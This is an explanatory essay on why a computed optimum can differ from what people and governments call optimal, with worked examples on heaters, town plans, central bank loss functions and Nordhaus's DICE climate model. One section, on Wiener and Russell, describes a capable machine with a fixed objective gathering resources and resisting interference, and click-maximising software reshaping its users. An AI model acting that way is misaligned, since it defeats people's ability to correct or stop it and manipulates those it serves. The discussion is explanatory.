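# Can a machine's optimal outcome differ from what people and governments call optimal?

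## What "optimal" means to a controller, an economist, a politician and a voter

In engineering and computer science, an optimum is the available option that a model predicts will score best on a stated objective. Economists, engineers and public bodies have computed optima for matters on which people hold strong opinions, such as inflation, global warming, income tax, school opening times and who should receive donor organs. But "optimal" has other meanings in these fields. An economist may use it for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone worse off. A politician wants something that can pass, and a voter usually wants something that seems fair and is good for her own household. So the people who have to live with a computed optimum can reject it, sometimes with good reason, even when it is correct in the sense that no available option scores higher.

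### Objective, model and constraints

Suppose a program sets the power of a small electric heater. Without heating the room is at 10 °C, each kilowatt adds 2 degrees, and the occupant wants 20 °C. The program needs an objective function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. The natural score here is the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C, which the program minimizes. Engineers call an objective to be minimized a loss function. The program also needs a model, a description of what each choice leads to (here, temperature = 10 + 2 × kilowatts), and it must respect constraints, limits that no choice may break. If the heater can deliver at most 4 kilowatts, the optimum is 4 kilowatts and 18 °C, although the occupant would like it warmer. With a 5-kilowatt heater, the same wishes and the same objective would give an optimum of 20 °C.

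A system like this, which repeatedly sets the variables it commands so as to steer something towards the best score, is a controller. Most controllers have more than one aim. Suppose the occupant also worries about the electricity bill and changes the loss to

(temperature − 20)² + w × kilowatts.

The weight w sets how much one aim counts against the other. Putting the model into the formula gives (2u − 10)² + wu for a power of u kilowatts, which is smallest at u = 5 − w/8. The optimum is 4 kilowatts and 18 °C with w = 8, and 3 kilowatts and 16 °C with w = 16. Both settings lie on the trade-off curve (or Pareto frontier), the set of options on which one aim can improve only if another gets worse. The program can trace the whole curve, but a person has to choose w, and two people who share the room may want different values.

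### The economist's standards

Economists face the same choice of weights for whole societies, and many have tried to avoid making it. Their main tool is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Economists can apply this test without deciding whose welfare matters more, but it settles very little. As a McGraw Hill economics textbook points out, an economy with given resources and technology has infinitely many Pareto-efficient allocations, which differ in how well each person does, and choosing among them takes a value judgement. The same principle usually cannot rank the world with a public policy against the world without it, because most policies hurt some groups and benefit others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains.

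In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed getting round this by counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The encyclopedia's objection is that if the winners do pay, everybody gains and the ordinary Pareto test is enough, while if they don't, the losers still lose, even though they could have been paid. The test also tends to favour the rich, who can offer more money. Cost-benefit analysis still commonly relies on closely related calculations.

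The alternative is to make the value judgement openly. A social welfare function, which Abram Bergson introduced in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed, ranks outcomes by combining the situations of all members of a society. Its general form is W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is a state of society and Uᵢ(x) is how well person i fares in it. The utilitarian version adds up the U's. The maximin version uses only the smallest U, the welfare of the worst-off person, and a continuous range of functions lies between the two. Economists often speak of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises W.

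Some critics object to the whole device. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects that theorists falsely model the government as an all-knowing, benevolent dictator. Amartya Sen, a major contributor to social choice theory, opened his 1970 book by comparing optimisation exercises of this kind to romantic songs about an abstract motherland. *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes that line and asks whether "society" can have an objective at all. Both complaints are about who is supposed to be doing the maximising, not about the mathematics.

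### The politician's and the voter's

A politician needs votes. In an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Boudreaux and Lee observe that needing at least a simple majority almost always forces a policy's supporters to give up something of value to others. A politician also needs a lawful procedure, in which the right body makes the decision in the way the rules prescribe. Philosophers disagree about whether procedure alone determines if a decision is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, some think it does, while others think the quality of the result counts as well, or instead.

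A politician who maximises support may favour a policy that leaves most people worse off, because support depends on what people notice. Blinder (2026), in *Worlds Apart*, gives the example of a tax break that gives 10 people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. An economist will call it bad policy because the losses are twice the gains. But the ten winners will notice and be grateful, and some of them will contribute to campaigns, while hardly anyone will miss a dollar. If everybody voted their own interest in a referendum, the tax break would lose by 20 million votes to 10, so a politician who supports it isn't simply following the majority.

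What counts as optimal also depends on the time horizon. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, says that political advisers often look no further ahead than the next opinion poll, and he estimates that the policy phase of an American presidential term rarely lasts more than 12 to 18 months. He is almost as critical of his fellow economists, who he says tend to compare one settled state with another, such as free trade with protection, and overlook the jobs lost and towns ruined in the transition. A score computed only for the settled state leaves out the years people live through before reaching it.

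Voters have their own interests and also views about fairness. Blinder judges that perceived fairness almost always beats efficiency in politics. He says the theory of optimal taxation plays no role in legislative debates about tax, which are mostly about fairness. This is one well-placed economist's testimony, without data, but others with similar experience have said much the same. Blinder (2024) quotes Arthur Okun, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and wrote in 1970 that on a number of issues most economists of both parties would disagree with most of Congress. That need not mean Congress is wrong. The New Republic's *Why Good Economics Make Bad Politics* complains at length about the results but accepts that there is nothing wrong with a democracy making its decisions politically.

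The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics, thought that experts could get the weights from the politicians themselves. In the method described in *Cooperation Between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences* (Frisch, 1971), the expert starts with a guess at the politicians' "preference function" (their objective function) and then interviews them. Each question offers two packages, such as low unemployment with high inflation or the reverse, and the politician picks one or calls them equal. The expert then changes a single number, each time to the midpoint between a value at which the politician chose one package and a value at which he chose the other, until he can no longer choose. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they approach this point, and suggested that the expert could time them with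 a stopwatch. A computer then uses the preference function to work out the optimal path for the economy.

Frisch expected the politicians to object to the first optimum. In the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' transcript of the lecture, they say "no, this is not precisely what we want". The expert then revises the function and tries again, until the politicians are content or accept that they can't have everything at once. Frisch thought parliament should spend most of its time debating a compromise version of the function instead of one measure after another. The scheme is attractive partly because it treats the first optimum as a draft. But the function represents the preferences of whoever governs. Frisch said it could describe a junta as well as a parliament, and an outcome that is optimal for a junta may have little value to anyone else.

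### Three plans for a town of five

These standards can differ widely even when everyone agrees on the facts. For example, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve live in a town that must choose one of three plans. The numbers are each resident's gain or loss under each plan.

| Plan | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 80 | −5 |
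| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Z | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Plan X has the highest total, and Plan Y gives the worst-off resident the most. If everyone votes for whichever plan gives them more, Z beats X by four votes to one and Y by three to two. Pareto efficiency can't rank the three plans, because switching from any one to another makes at least one resident worse off.

Giving extra weight to the worst-off resident does not reconcile these answers. Suppose a planner scores each plan by its total plus k times the gain of the worst-off resident. Then X scores 80 − 5k, Y scores 50 + 10k and Z scores 42. X is optimal when k is below 2 and Y when k is above 2. Z is not optimal for any positive k, although it wins every vote. A planner who counted only Ben, Cleo and Dan would choose Z, and a majority of three does roughly the same when it votes in its own interest.

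Impartial observers can also disagree about which option is best. John Harsanyi argued in 1953 that an impartial observer should choose as if she had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. On that view, X offers her 16 on average, Y offers 10 and Z offers 8.4, so she should take X. But a very cautious observer might give more weight to X's four-in-five chance of losing 5 and take Y instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that enough aversion to risk brings Harsanyi's observer arbitrarily close to maximin. A single voter could also change the result of the vote. If Ben decides that Z treats Ada and Eve unfairly and switches to Y, then Y beats both X and Z.

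These results also depend heavily on an unstated constraint, that residents don't share their gains. If Ada could give 21 to each of her neighbours, X would leave all five residents with 16, more than anyone gets under Y or Z. This is the compensation Kaldor had in mind, and most of the disagreement disappears if Ada actually pays it, though she would rather keep her 100. Alternatively, she could pay 20 each to Ben and Cleo, which would be a compromise or a bribe depending on the town's law. That would raise them to 15, and X would win by three votes to two against either alternative, while Dan and Eve would lose 5 each.

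### Four sources of divergence

A computed optimum can differ from the outcome people would call best for four reasons, each with a different remedy.

The model may be wrong. If somebody leaves a window open, each kilowatt adds one degree instead of two, and the 3 kilowatts produce 13 °C instead of 16 °C. In the town, if Ada's 100 turns out to be 30, X has the lowest total of the three plans. People with different values can agree that these are errors, and better data or a thermometer will often correct them.

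The objective may leave out something people care about. If the constraints leave it out too, it is an unmodelled concern. The heater's loss function has no term for noise and no constraint limits it, so the program will choose the most economical setting even if it rattles all night. Someone who notices can add a term or a limit. Until then, the omission can do more damage the harder the program optimises, and a theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which this happens.

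People may weigh the aims differently. Mathematically, this is similar to the case of the rattling heater, since leaving out a concern is the same as giving it a weight of zero. But an omission can be easier to fix, because everyone may be glad to add noise to the formula once someone mentions it. If Ada thinks k should be 1 and Eve thinks it should be 3, they agree about what each plan does and which things matter, so further measurement won't settle their disagreement. Value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that don't all reduce to one, makes the difficulty worse, as does Arrow's theorem on the limits of any method for combining people's rankings.

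Finally, people may object to how a choice was made or who made it. An objective defined on outcomes can miss this, as a case Peter Diamond raised in 1967 shows. Two people want a thing that only one of them can have. A planner who maximises expected total welfare has no reason to prefer a coin toss to handing it to one of them, because exactly one person gets it either way. Yet the toss gives both the same chance, and that seems to matter. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues more broadly that democratic procedures are essential to legitimacy because they respect value pluralism and because people learn from deciding together. If she is right, a town council has reason to insist on a vote even when a program has already found the plan the council would have chosen. A designer could add a bonus for lotteries to the objective, but it is much harder to see what term could give a program the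 authority to decide.

### Wiener's warning and Russell's "standard model"

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, usually trace the worry about objectives to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...". He had in mind the draughts-playing programs of the day, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity until its owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, and a machine that trains on war games whose rules don't match what the country wants and wins on points at the expense of national survival.

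People quote that line often and tend to drop the condition he attached to it. Wiener was writing about machines that act too quickly or too irrevocably for anyone to step in once they have started. Frisch's politicians were safer in this respect, since they saw their optimum on paper and could send it back. (Frisch knew Wiener, and in the same 1971 lecture held him up as an example of supreme intelligence combined with extreme naivety.)

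Some sixty years after Wiener, the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned the warning into a criticism of his whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" in which people fix an objective and a machine pursues it. Control theorists follow this model when they minimise a cost function, as do statisticians who minimise expected loss and economists who maximise welfare. Russell argues that outside the laboratory people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective may gather resources and resist interference to achieve it. His everyday example is software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. He says it learns to change users so that their clicks become more predictable, though the support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote.

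Russell proposes that the machine start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Suppose an action is equally likely to benefit someone by 20 units or harm her by 10. If the machine acts at once, the average gain is 5. If it first lets her switch it off, and she knows whether the action would help or harm her, she will stop it only when it would harm her, and the average gain rises to 10. So a machine that is unsure what people want can do better by letting them stop it, at least while they know their own interests better than it does.

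This helps most with objectives that leave something out. Russell says it is an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Even if a machine had perfectly learned the preferences of Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, and so had the table of gains and losses, it would still need a rule for choosing among X, Y and Z.

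## Steering inflation and unemployment by minimising a loss

A central bank has a problem much like the heater's. It sets one main variable, a short-term interest rate, and wants to keep both inflation and unemployment close to chosen targets. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows price rises but raises unemployment. Economists write a model of these effects and a loss function that penalises missing the targets. A computer can then search for the path of interest rates with the lowest loss. Engineers call this optimal control, and economists adopted it from them in the 1950s and 1960s.

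### One shock, three optima

Suppose a central bank aims for 2% inflation and 4% unemployment, and its loss is

(inflation − 2)² + λ(unemployment − 4)².

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on unemployment. Suppose energy prices jump and inflation rises to 5% while unemployment stays at 4%. The model predicts that tightening by an amount a will give inflation of 5 − a and unemployment of 4 + 0.5a. The loss is therefore (3 − a)² + 0.25λa², which is smallest at a = 3/(1 + 0.25λ).

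| λ | Tightening | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.5% | 4.75% |

Three banks using the same data, model and software could arrive at these three answers without any making a mistake. In a labour force of about 170 million, roughly that of the United States, about 1.3 million more people would be out of work under the first answer than under the last.

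The squares also matter, because they make one miss of two points as bad as four misses of one point and treat misses in both directions alike. If the target is 4%, unemployment of 3% counts as badly as 5%. Few voters would object to the lower figure, and central bankers have changed their position on whether to treat the two alike. In 2020 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) announced that it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, rather than to deviations in either direction, but it dropped the word "shortfalls" in 2025. Economists usually explain that they adopted the squares for convenience, because they made complicated models with random shocks easy to solve. *A Feasible and Objective Concept of Optimal Monetary Policy* (Duarte, 2009) examines that account.

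### Where the weights came from

*The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) traces the approach to Jan Tinbergen, the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau. Tinbergen began with fixed numerical targets and asked when a government could hit all of them. In a linear model, the government needs at least as many independent instruments as targets. The bank in the example has one instrument and two targets, so it can hit 2% inflation or 4% unemployment but not both.

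Henri Theil replaced the fixed targets with a loss function, so that a government with too few instruments to hit every target could still compute the least bad option. He also included the instruments in the loss, so that a government could penalise abrupt changes of policy. His method always gives an answer, but somebody has to choose how much weight each term in the loss receives.

Ragnar Frisch hoped to learn politicians' preferences by interviewing them, and in October 1970 he tried his method of paired packages on a senior official in the Norwegian finance ministry. The official listed 17 things that mattered to him, and Frisch used the first five: unemployment, economic growth, regional inequality of income, consumer prices and the trade balance. He wanted the official to choose between packages in what he called the "Santa Claus sense", as if either would simply arrive, without considering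 the policies needed to produce it. When the French economist Maurice Allais questioned the method, Frisch replied in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that politicians don't know econometrics, which was why the interviewer should ask only for choices of this kind.

One answer looked absurd because it meant the official would have given up a whole percentage point of annual growth to improve the trade balance by 123 million kroner, according to the transcript from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. Frisch attributed this to the very large trade deficit in the packages being compared, which had frightened the official. Frisch had assumed constant weights, though he knew this was unrealistic over such wide ranges. The official's answers did better on a consistency check, where the rate at which he traded unemployment against regional inequality was 0.675 when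 computed directly and about 0.72 when worked out through a third variable. So the interviews did measure something fairly stable, at least in one man on one occasion, though a weight measured near a crisis may be useless in ordinary times.

Frisch's approach had little effect in practice. Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, says that Frisch guessed much of the data in his models and that his work on preference functions stayed academic. He writes that the vision of politicians and experts computing an optimal policy together "continues to be a dream", and he thinks Frisch's idea of party politics was too simple. Tinbergen had doubted from the start that anyone could specify a preference function, and Frisch himself had worried about the reliability of the models. *How econometric models help policy makers* (2004), a paper from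 the Dutch planning bureau, finds that both worries were justified. Dutch policymakers and modellers instead work by trial and error, going back and forth as Frisch proposed but without his formula.

### The Federal Reserve's computed paths

Fed staff do write the formula down. They regularly compute optimal paths for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and some of these became public in 2012. The Fed's policy rate had been near zero since late 2008, and unemployment was still above 8%. In a speech that June, *Perspectives on monetary policy*, Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, compared three recommended paths for the rate (Yellen, 2012). Two came from simple rules, which set the rate by a short formula from inflation and the output gap (the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce). Under the best-known rule, published by John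 Taylor in 1993, the Fed would have raised rates immediately. Under a variant that responds twice as strongly to the output gap, it would have waited until the end of 2014. The third, the optimal-control path, was computed with FRB/US, the Fed's large model of the American economy, and stayed near zero until late 2015.

By November the optimal path stayed near zero until early 2016. Beckner (2012), reporting that month's speech, quotes Yellen's claim that the second rule would prolong high unemployment "without any measurable gains" on inflation, while the optimal policy gave better outcomes. Better outcomes were to be expected because an optimal path has the lowest loss in the model that produced it, and the test used the same model.

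Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, published the details. Their loss function adds up, over 20 years of quarters,

0.99ᵗ × [(inflation − 2)² + (unemployment − u\*)² + (change in the interest rate)²],

where u\* is the normal long-run rate of unemployment and 0.99ᵗ makes losses count slightly less the later they come. The third term, which discourages abrupt changes in rates, is an instance of Theil's device. All three weights equal 1. Starting from the outlook of September 2012, the optimal path leaves zero three quarters later than committee members themselves were projecting, and stays below their projection for almost four years. Unemployment falls faster. Later in the decade it drops below normal for a while, and inflation rises somewhat above 2%.

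The staff then changed the assumptions one at a time. Raising the weight on unemployment to 10 delayed the first rate rise by another three quarters, and raising the weight on inflation to 10 made rates somewhat higher. But the model and the forecast mattered at least as much. In a newer version of FRB/US, inflation reacted less to unemployment, and rates rose more slowly. By late 2014, with the new model and a brighter outlook, the optimal first rate rise under the same loss function came before the date committee members were projecting, the reverse of the result two years earlier.

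Someone who sees only the bank's decision cannot tell whether the bank cares more about unemployment or expects tightening to raise it more. Suppose that in the earlier example each unit of tightening adds a full point to unemployment instead of half a point. Then the optimal tightening with λ = 1 is 1.5, the same amount a bank with λ = 4 would choose under the original model.

Some economists thought the exercise unsound. *The future of federal reserve policy* (2012), a post on the New Monetarism blog, called it shocking that Yellen took the model seriously, since FRB/US seemed to resemble large models that economists had discredited as policy tools by the mid-1970s. This was an acknowledged guess, based on documentation that was 16 years old. The objection comes from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people who understand a policy change their behaviour in response, so relationships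 estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The Fed's simulations allow for this in one respect, because the investors and wage-setters in them foresee the whole path of interest rates. But the simulations also make the strong assumption that these people believe the Fed will stick to that path.

### Why people may not believe an optimal plan

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the best plan for a government to announce may be one it will later have good reason to abandon. If people expect this, they won't believe the plan. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

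The following example is closer to the version that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983. Workers and firms fix wages for the year according to the inflation they expect. If they guess right, unemployment is 5%. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, because prices rise while wages stay fixed, so employers hire more people. The bank still wants 2% inflation and 4% unemployment, with λ = 1.

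Suppose the bank promises 2% inflation, everyone believes it, and it keeps its promise. Unemployment is 5% and the loss is 1. But once wages are fixed, the bank can let inflation rise to 2.5%, which lowers unemployment to 4.5% and the loss to 0.5. Next year workers expect 2.5%, so the bank's best choice is 2.75%. This continues until inflation reaches 3%, where raising it slightly further would add as much to the loss through inflation as it would remove through unemployment. Everyone now expects 3%, so unemployment is back at 5% and the loss is 2. The bank chose the optimum at every step, but its loss is twice what it would have been if it had kept its promise.

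Workers who understand the bank's objective will expect 3% inflation from the start. Putting more weight on unemployment makes the outcome worse, since with λ = 4 inflation settles at 6% and unemployment is still 5%.

One remedy is for the bank to bind itself to a rule. Another is reputation, since Acocella and colleagues note that fear of losing the public's trust may outweigh the temptation to cheat when the game repeats. The bank can also remove the temptation by aiming for 5% unemployment, the rate it can actually sustain. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about unemployment than society does. In this model a banker with λ = 0 delivers 2% inflation and 5% unemployment, which is better *by society's own loss function* than what a banker who shared that function would deliver. So society may do better by giving its controller an objective different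 from its own. The drawback is that this banker also handles the energy shock as in the first row of the table, with unemployment at 5.5%.

The Fed's simulations already aim for the normal rate of unemployment, so they avoid that temptation. They face the opposite one, to raise interest rates sooner than promised. With rates at zero, the Fed could not cut further, but it could promise to keep them low for longer than it would later want to. In the Federal Reserve's *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model, Accessible Data* (2014), the policy rate at the end of 2012 is 0.13% both in the baseline and on the optimal path, yet the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds is 0.34% in the baseline and −0.03% on the optimal path. The whole difference in yields comes from what investors believe about later years. Brayton and colleagues say that policymakers who reconsidered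 in 2016, ignoring the old plan, would not want to carry it out, because by then it would mean inflation above target and unemployment below normal, and the benefits would already have arrived. *Pitfalls makeup strategies mitigating effective lower bound*, an article from the Cato Institute, adds that a central bank unsure of its own model may struggle to commit to such a strategy. The Fed's committee never promised to follow the computed path, and it first raised rates in December 2015.

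### Elections and interest rates

Politicians have a more familiar reason to depart from the optimum, which is that they want to be re-elected. Tightening usually raises unemployment before it has its full effect on inflation, while an unexpected boom creates jobs before it raises inflation. William Nordhaus worked out in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975) how a government can exploit these delays by stimulating the economy before the vote and leaving the inflation for afterwards. In the energy-shock example, suppose the next election falls after unemployment rises but before inflation falls. A politician who looks no further than the election would then choose not to tighten at all, whatever the value of λ.

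Many governments have therefore handed interest rates to officials whom they can't easily dismiss. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports this arrangement, but the arrangement also lets unelected people choose the weight on unemployment. In the United States, President Donald Trump openly attacked it in 2025, repeatedly demanding much lower rates. In July he wrote that the Fed's rate was at least three points too high and that each point cost the government $360 billion a year in refinancing. That figure is about 1% of the federal debt, so it holds only if the government refinances everything at once. Still, the cost of government borrowing is a real concern, and the Fed staff's loss function omits it. Most economists want to keep it out, because a central bank that sets rates to help the treasury will find it harder to convince anyone that it will fight inflation.

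The dispute soon shifted from how high rates should be to who should set them. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denied the allegations and sued to keep her post. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. He said the testimony was a pretext and the real cause was the Fed's refusal to follow the president's preferences on rates.

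The committee was itself divided in December 2025, when it cut its rate by a quarter of a point with three members dissenting. Stephen Miran, whom Trump had appointed that year, wanted a cut twice as large, and Austan Goolsbee and Jeffrey Schmid wanted no cut. The members had much the same statistics, but they could have disagreed about the forecast or the weights, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

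### What the public minds

One could try to set the weights by measuring how inflation and unemployment affect people, instead of asking politicians. Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald did this in *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment* (2001). They used surveys in which about a quarter of a million people in Europe rated their satisfaction with life, mostly during the 1970s and 1980s, and measured how the answers varied with each country's inflation and unemployment, after allowing for personal circumstances. An extra percentage point of unemployment lowered average satisfaction as much as about 1.7 points of inflation. The "misery index", which adds the two rates together, therefore gives unemployment too little weight.

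Their 1.7 differs from λ because it is a constant rate of exchange between unemployment and inflation, whereas the rate in a quadratic loss depends on how far each variable is from its target. With λ set to 1.7, the two rates match when inflation and unemployment are equally far from target. In the energy-shock example, each unit of tightening lowers inflation by one point and raises unemployment by 0.5 points. At the constant rate, that rise in unemployment is as bad as 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85 points of inflation, so the bank should tighten until something else stops it. If each unit raised unemployment by 0.6 points instead, the harm would be equivalent to 1.02 points of inflation, and the bank should not tighten at all. The 1.7 is also an average, so it doesn't reflect how unevenly the harm is spread: inflation takes a little from nearly everyone, while the extra unemployment falls very heavily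 on a few.

Inflation looks worse when researchers ask people about it directly. Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed Americans for *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (2024), and their main complaint was that their wages don't keep up with prices. They also described stress and unfairness, because they thought that high earners' pay rose faster and that employers could afford to raise wages but chose not to. Hardly any of them associated inflation with lower unemployment. Their answers are therefore hard to use as weights, because people who see no trade-off haven't said how they would make it. But a loss function that contains only the inflation rate misses much of what they object to, especially the unfairness.

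People may reject the target as well as the weight. When Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues asked American consumers what long-run inflation rate they would like, the average answer was about 0.2% (*Inflation Preferences*, 2024). With that target instead of 2%, and λ = 1, the optimal response to the energy shock would be much harsher, with inflation at about 1.2% and unemployment at 5.9%. Most economists would call such a low target a mistake, because a little inflation gives a central bank more room to cut rates in a slump. Consumers might change their minds if someone explained this to them.

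### The case for writing the weights down

The best argument for writing down a loss function is that a central bank's decisions imply weights whether or not it states them. A bank that responds to the energy shock with a tightening of 2 has acted as if λ were 2. Outsiders can try to infer the weights from such decisions. In *The Policy Preferences of the US Federal Reserve*, Dennis (2004) assumed that the Fed was setting policy optimally and estimated its objective together with its model of the economy. For the period after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, this gave an implicit inflation target of about 1.4%, though the Fed had never announced one at the time. The Fed could have stated its target directly, without the years of data and strong assumption that this estimate required.

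A loss function is also easier to criticise when it is written down. Anyone who thinks equal weights undervalue jobs can see in the Fed staff's note what a weight of 10 would do. Frisch expected his method to force each party to recognise and publicly admit the consequences of its position. He thought this would be extremely valuable even if the parties never agreed on a common function.

The defence has limits, because the loss function in the Fed's simulations belongs to the staff and the committee has never adopted it. Members may prefer it that way, since a published λ would give critics a number to attack. Economists also have to decide whose preferences the function should describe. *How can the preferences of policy makers be operationalised in optimum control*, a study of Slovenian fiscal policy, agrees with Frisch that for practical purposes it should describe those of the politicians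 in charge, including any selfish motives. And some of what policymakers know won't fit into any formula. Svensson and Tetlow (2005), in *Optimal Policy Projections*, deal with part of this by working out what adjustments would make the model reproduce the staff's judgement-based forecast, and then optimising with those adjustments included. This improves the forecast but doesn't supply the weights in the loss function.

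### Machines that learn monetary policy

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, offers another way to find the optimum. Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer tried it at Germany's central bank in *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They fitted a model to American data from 1987 to 2007 and trained a program to set the interest rate, penalising it for missing targets for inflation and the output gap. In a version that used a neural network to model the economy, the program's loss was more than 43% below that of the Fed's actual policy. This result assumes that the economy would have behaved in the same way under the new policy, which is the assumption Lucas warned against.

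*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2025) compares nine learning methods on a simple model estimated from US data, with a quadratic loss on inflation and unemployment as the reward. One of the simplest methods scored best, ahead of the more elaborate ones and Taylor's rule. All of these programs search for the optimum in a new way, but Theil would have recognised their objective, and a person still chose the weights.

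The objective is harder to find with language models. In *FOMC In Silico* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair simulated a meeting of the Fed's committee. They gave language-model agents economic data and profiles of the real members, then had them discuss and vote on the interest rate. The agents were meant to behave like those members, which is sensible if the aim is to study how a committee reaches its decisions. But the profiles don't specify how many points of inflation each member would accept to avoid a point of unemployment. Finding out would require asking the agents to choose between packages, two at a time, as Frisch did with his official in 1970.

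## The optimal amount of global warming in a climate-economy model

A central bank plans a few years ahead, and most of the people its policy hurts also live to benefit from it. Economists have applied the same mathematics to global warming, where cutting emissions costs money now and most of the benefit goes to people who haven't been born. The best-known calculation comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2018. In the version of his model from around that time, the optimal warming by 2100 was about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. In Paris in 2015, governments had agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C.

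### How DICE works

Nordhaus named his model DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. It has about 20 equations and treats the whole world as one economy run by one social planner. Time advances in steps of five years. In each step the world produces output Y from capital, labour and technology, which releases carbon dioxide:

emissions = σ × Y × (1 − μ).

Here σ (sigma) is the carbon dioxide released per unit of output, which falls gradually as technology improves, and μ (mu) is the share of emissions that the planner prevents. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air and warms the planet after a delay. Warming then destroys a share of output that grows with the square of the temperature increase. In the 2016 version, the loss was about 2% of output at 3 °C of warming and 8% at 6 °C.

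Preventing emissions also uses up output, and the last cuts are the most expensive. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, Nordhaus (2018) reports that, on average across six energy models, halving emissions costs slightly over 1% of output and eliminating them costs 3.5%.

The planner makes two choices at each step, how much output to invest and what share of emissions to prevent. The aim is to maximise

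W = Σ L(t) × U(c(t)) × D(t),

where L is the population, c is average consumption per person, U is the welfare a person gets from that consumption, and D is a discount factor that shrinks as t gets later. At the optimum, preventing one more tonne of carbon dioxide would cost exactly as much as the damage that tonne would do. Economists call this damage the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus's lecture puts it at $36, so the planner would tell a factory that can avoid a tonne for $20 to do so, and let a factory that would have to spend $60 go on emitting. A worldwide tax of $36 per tonne would lead to the same decisions without a planner.

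The optimum therefore still required new climate policies. Without them, warming in the model passed 4 °C by 2100, and Nordhaus estimated that the actual world carbon price was at most a tenth of $36. His optimum has also varied. In the lecture, he says only that it exceeds 3 °C in 2100. Kelleher's *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize* cites 2.8 °C from Nordhaus's 2013 book and 4 °C from one of the lecture's slides.

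### What a loss in a hundred years is worth today

Much of the dispute is about how fast D should shrink. Economists usually express this as a yearly discount rate on consumption:

r = δ + ηg.

The first term, δ (delta), is the rate at which the planner discounts welfare merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The symbol η (eta) measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the welfare from one more dollar falls by η%.

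Nordhaus used δ = 1.5% and η = 1.45. With growth of 2% a year, *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* gives r as 4.4%. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government that called for much faster cuts, used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, which makes r 1.4%. With continuous discounting, a loss after t years is valued today at e^(−rt) times its size. A loss of $1,000 billion a century away is therefore valued at about $12 billion at 4.4% and about $247 billion at 1.4%. A planner using the lower rate would pay about 20 times as much to prevent it.

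The two parts of the formula must be justified separately. With δ at 1.5%, welfare a century from now counts 77% less than the same welfare today. Frank Ramsey, the mathematician whose 1928 work led to the formula, thought it indefensible to give later people less weight, and many philosophers agree. Stern set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

The reason for including ηg is that richer people need the money less. At 2% growth, people will be about seven times richer in a century. Somebody who cares a lot about inequality will choose a high η, which in this formula means doing less for the future. But that follows only if the people whom warming harms will be rich. If their incomes don't grow, g is zero and the discount rate r drops to δ. Even with Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, the $1,000 billion loss is then worth $223 billion today.

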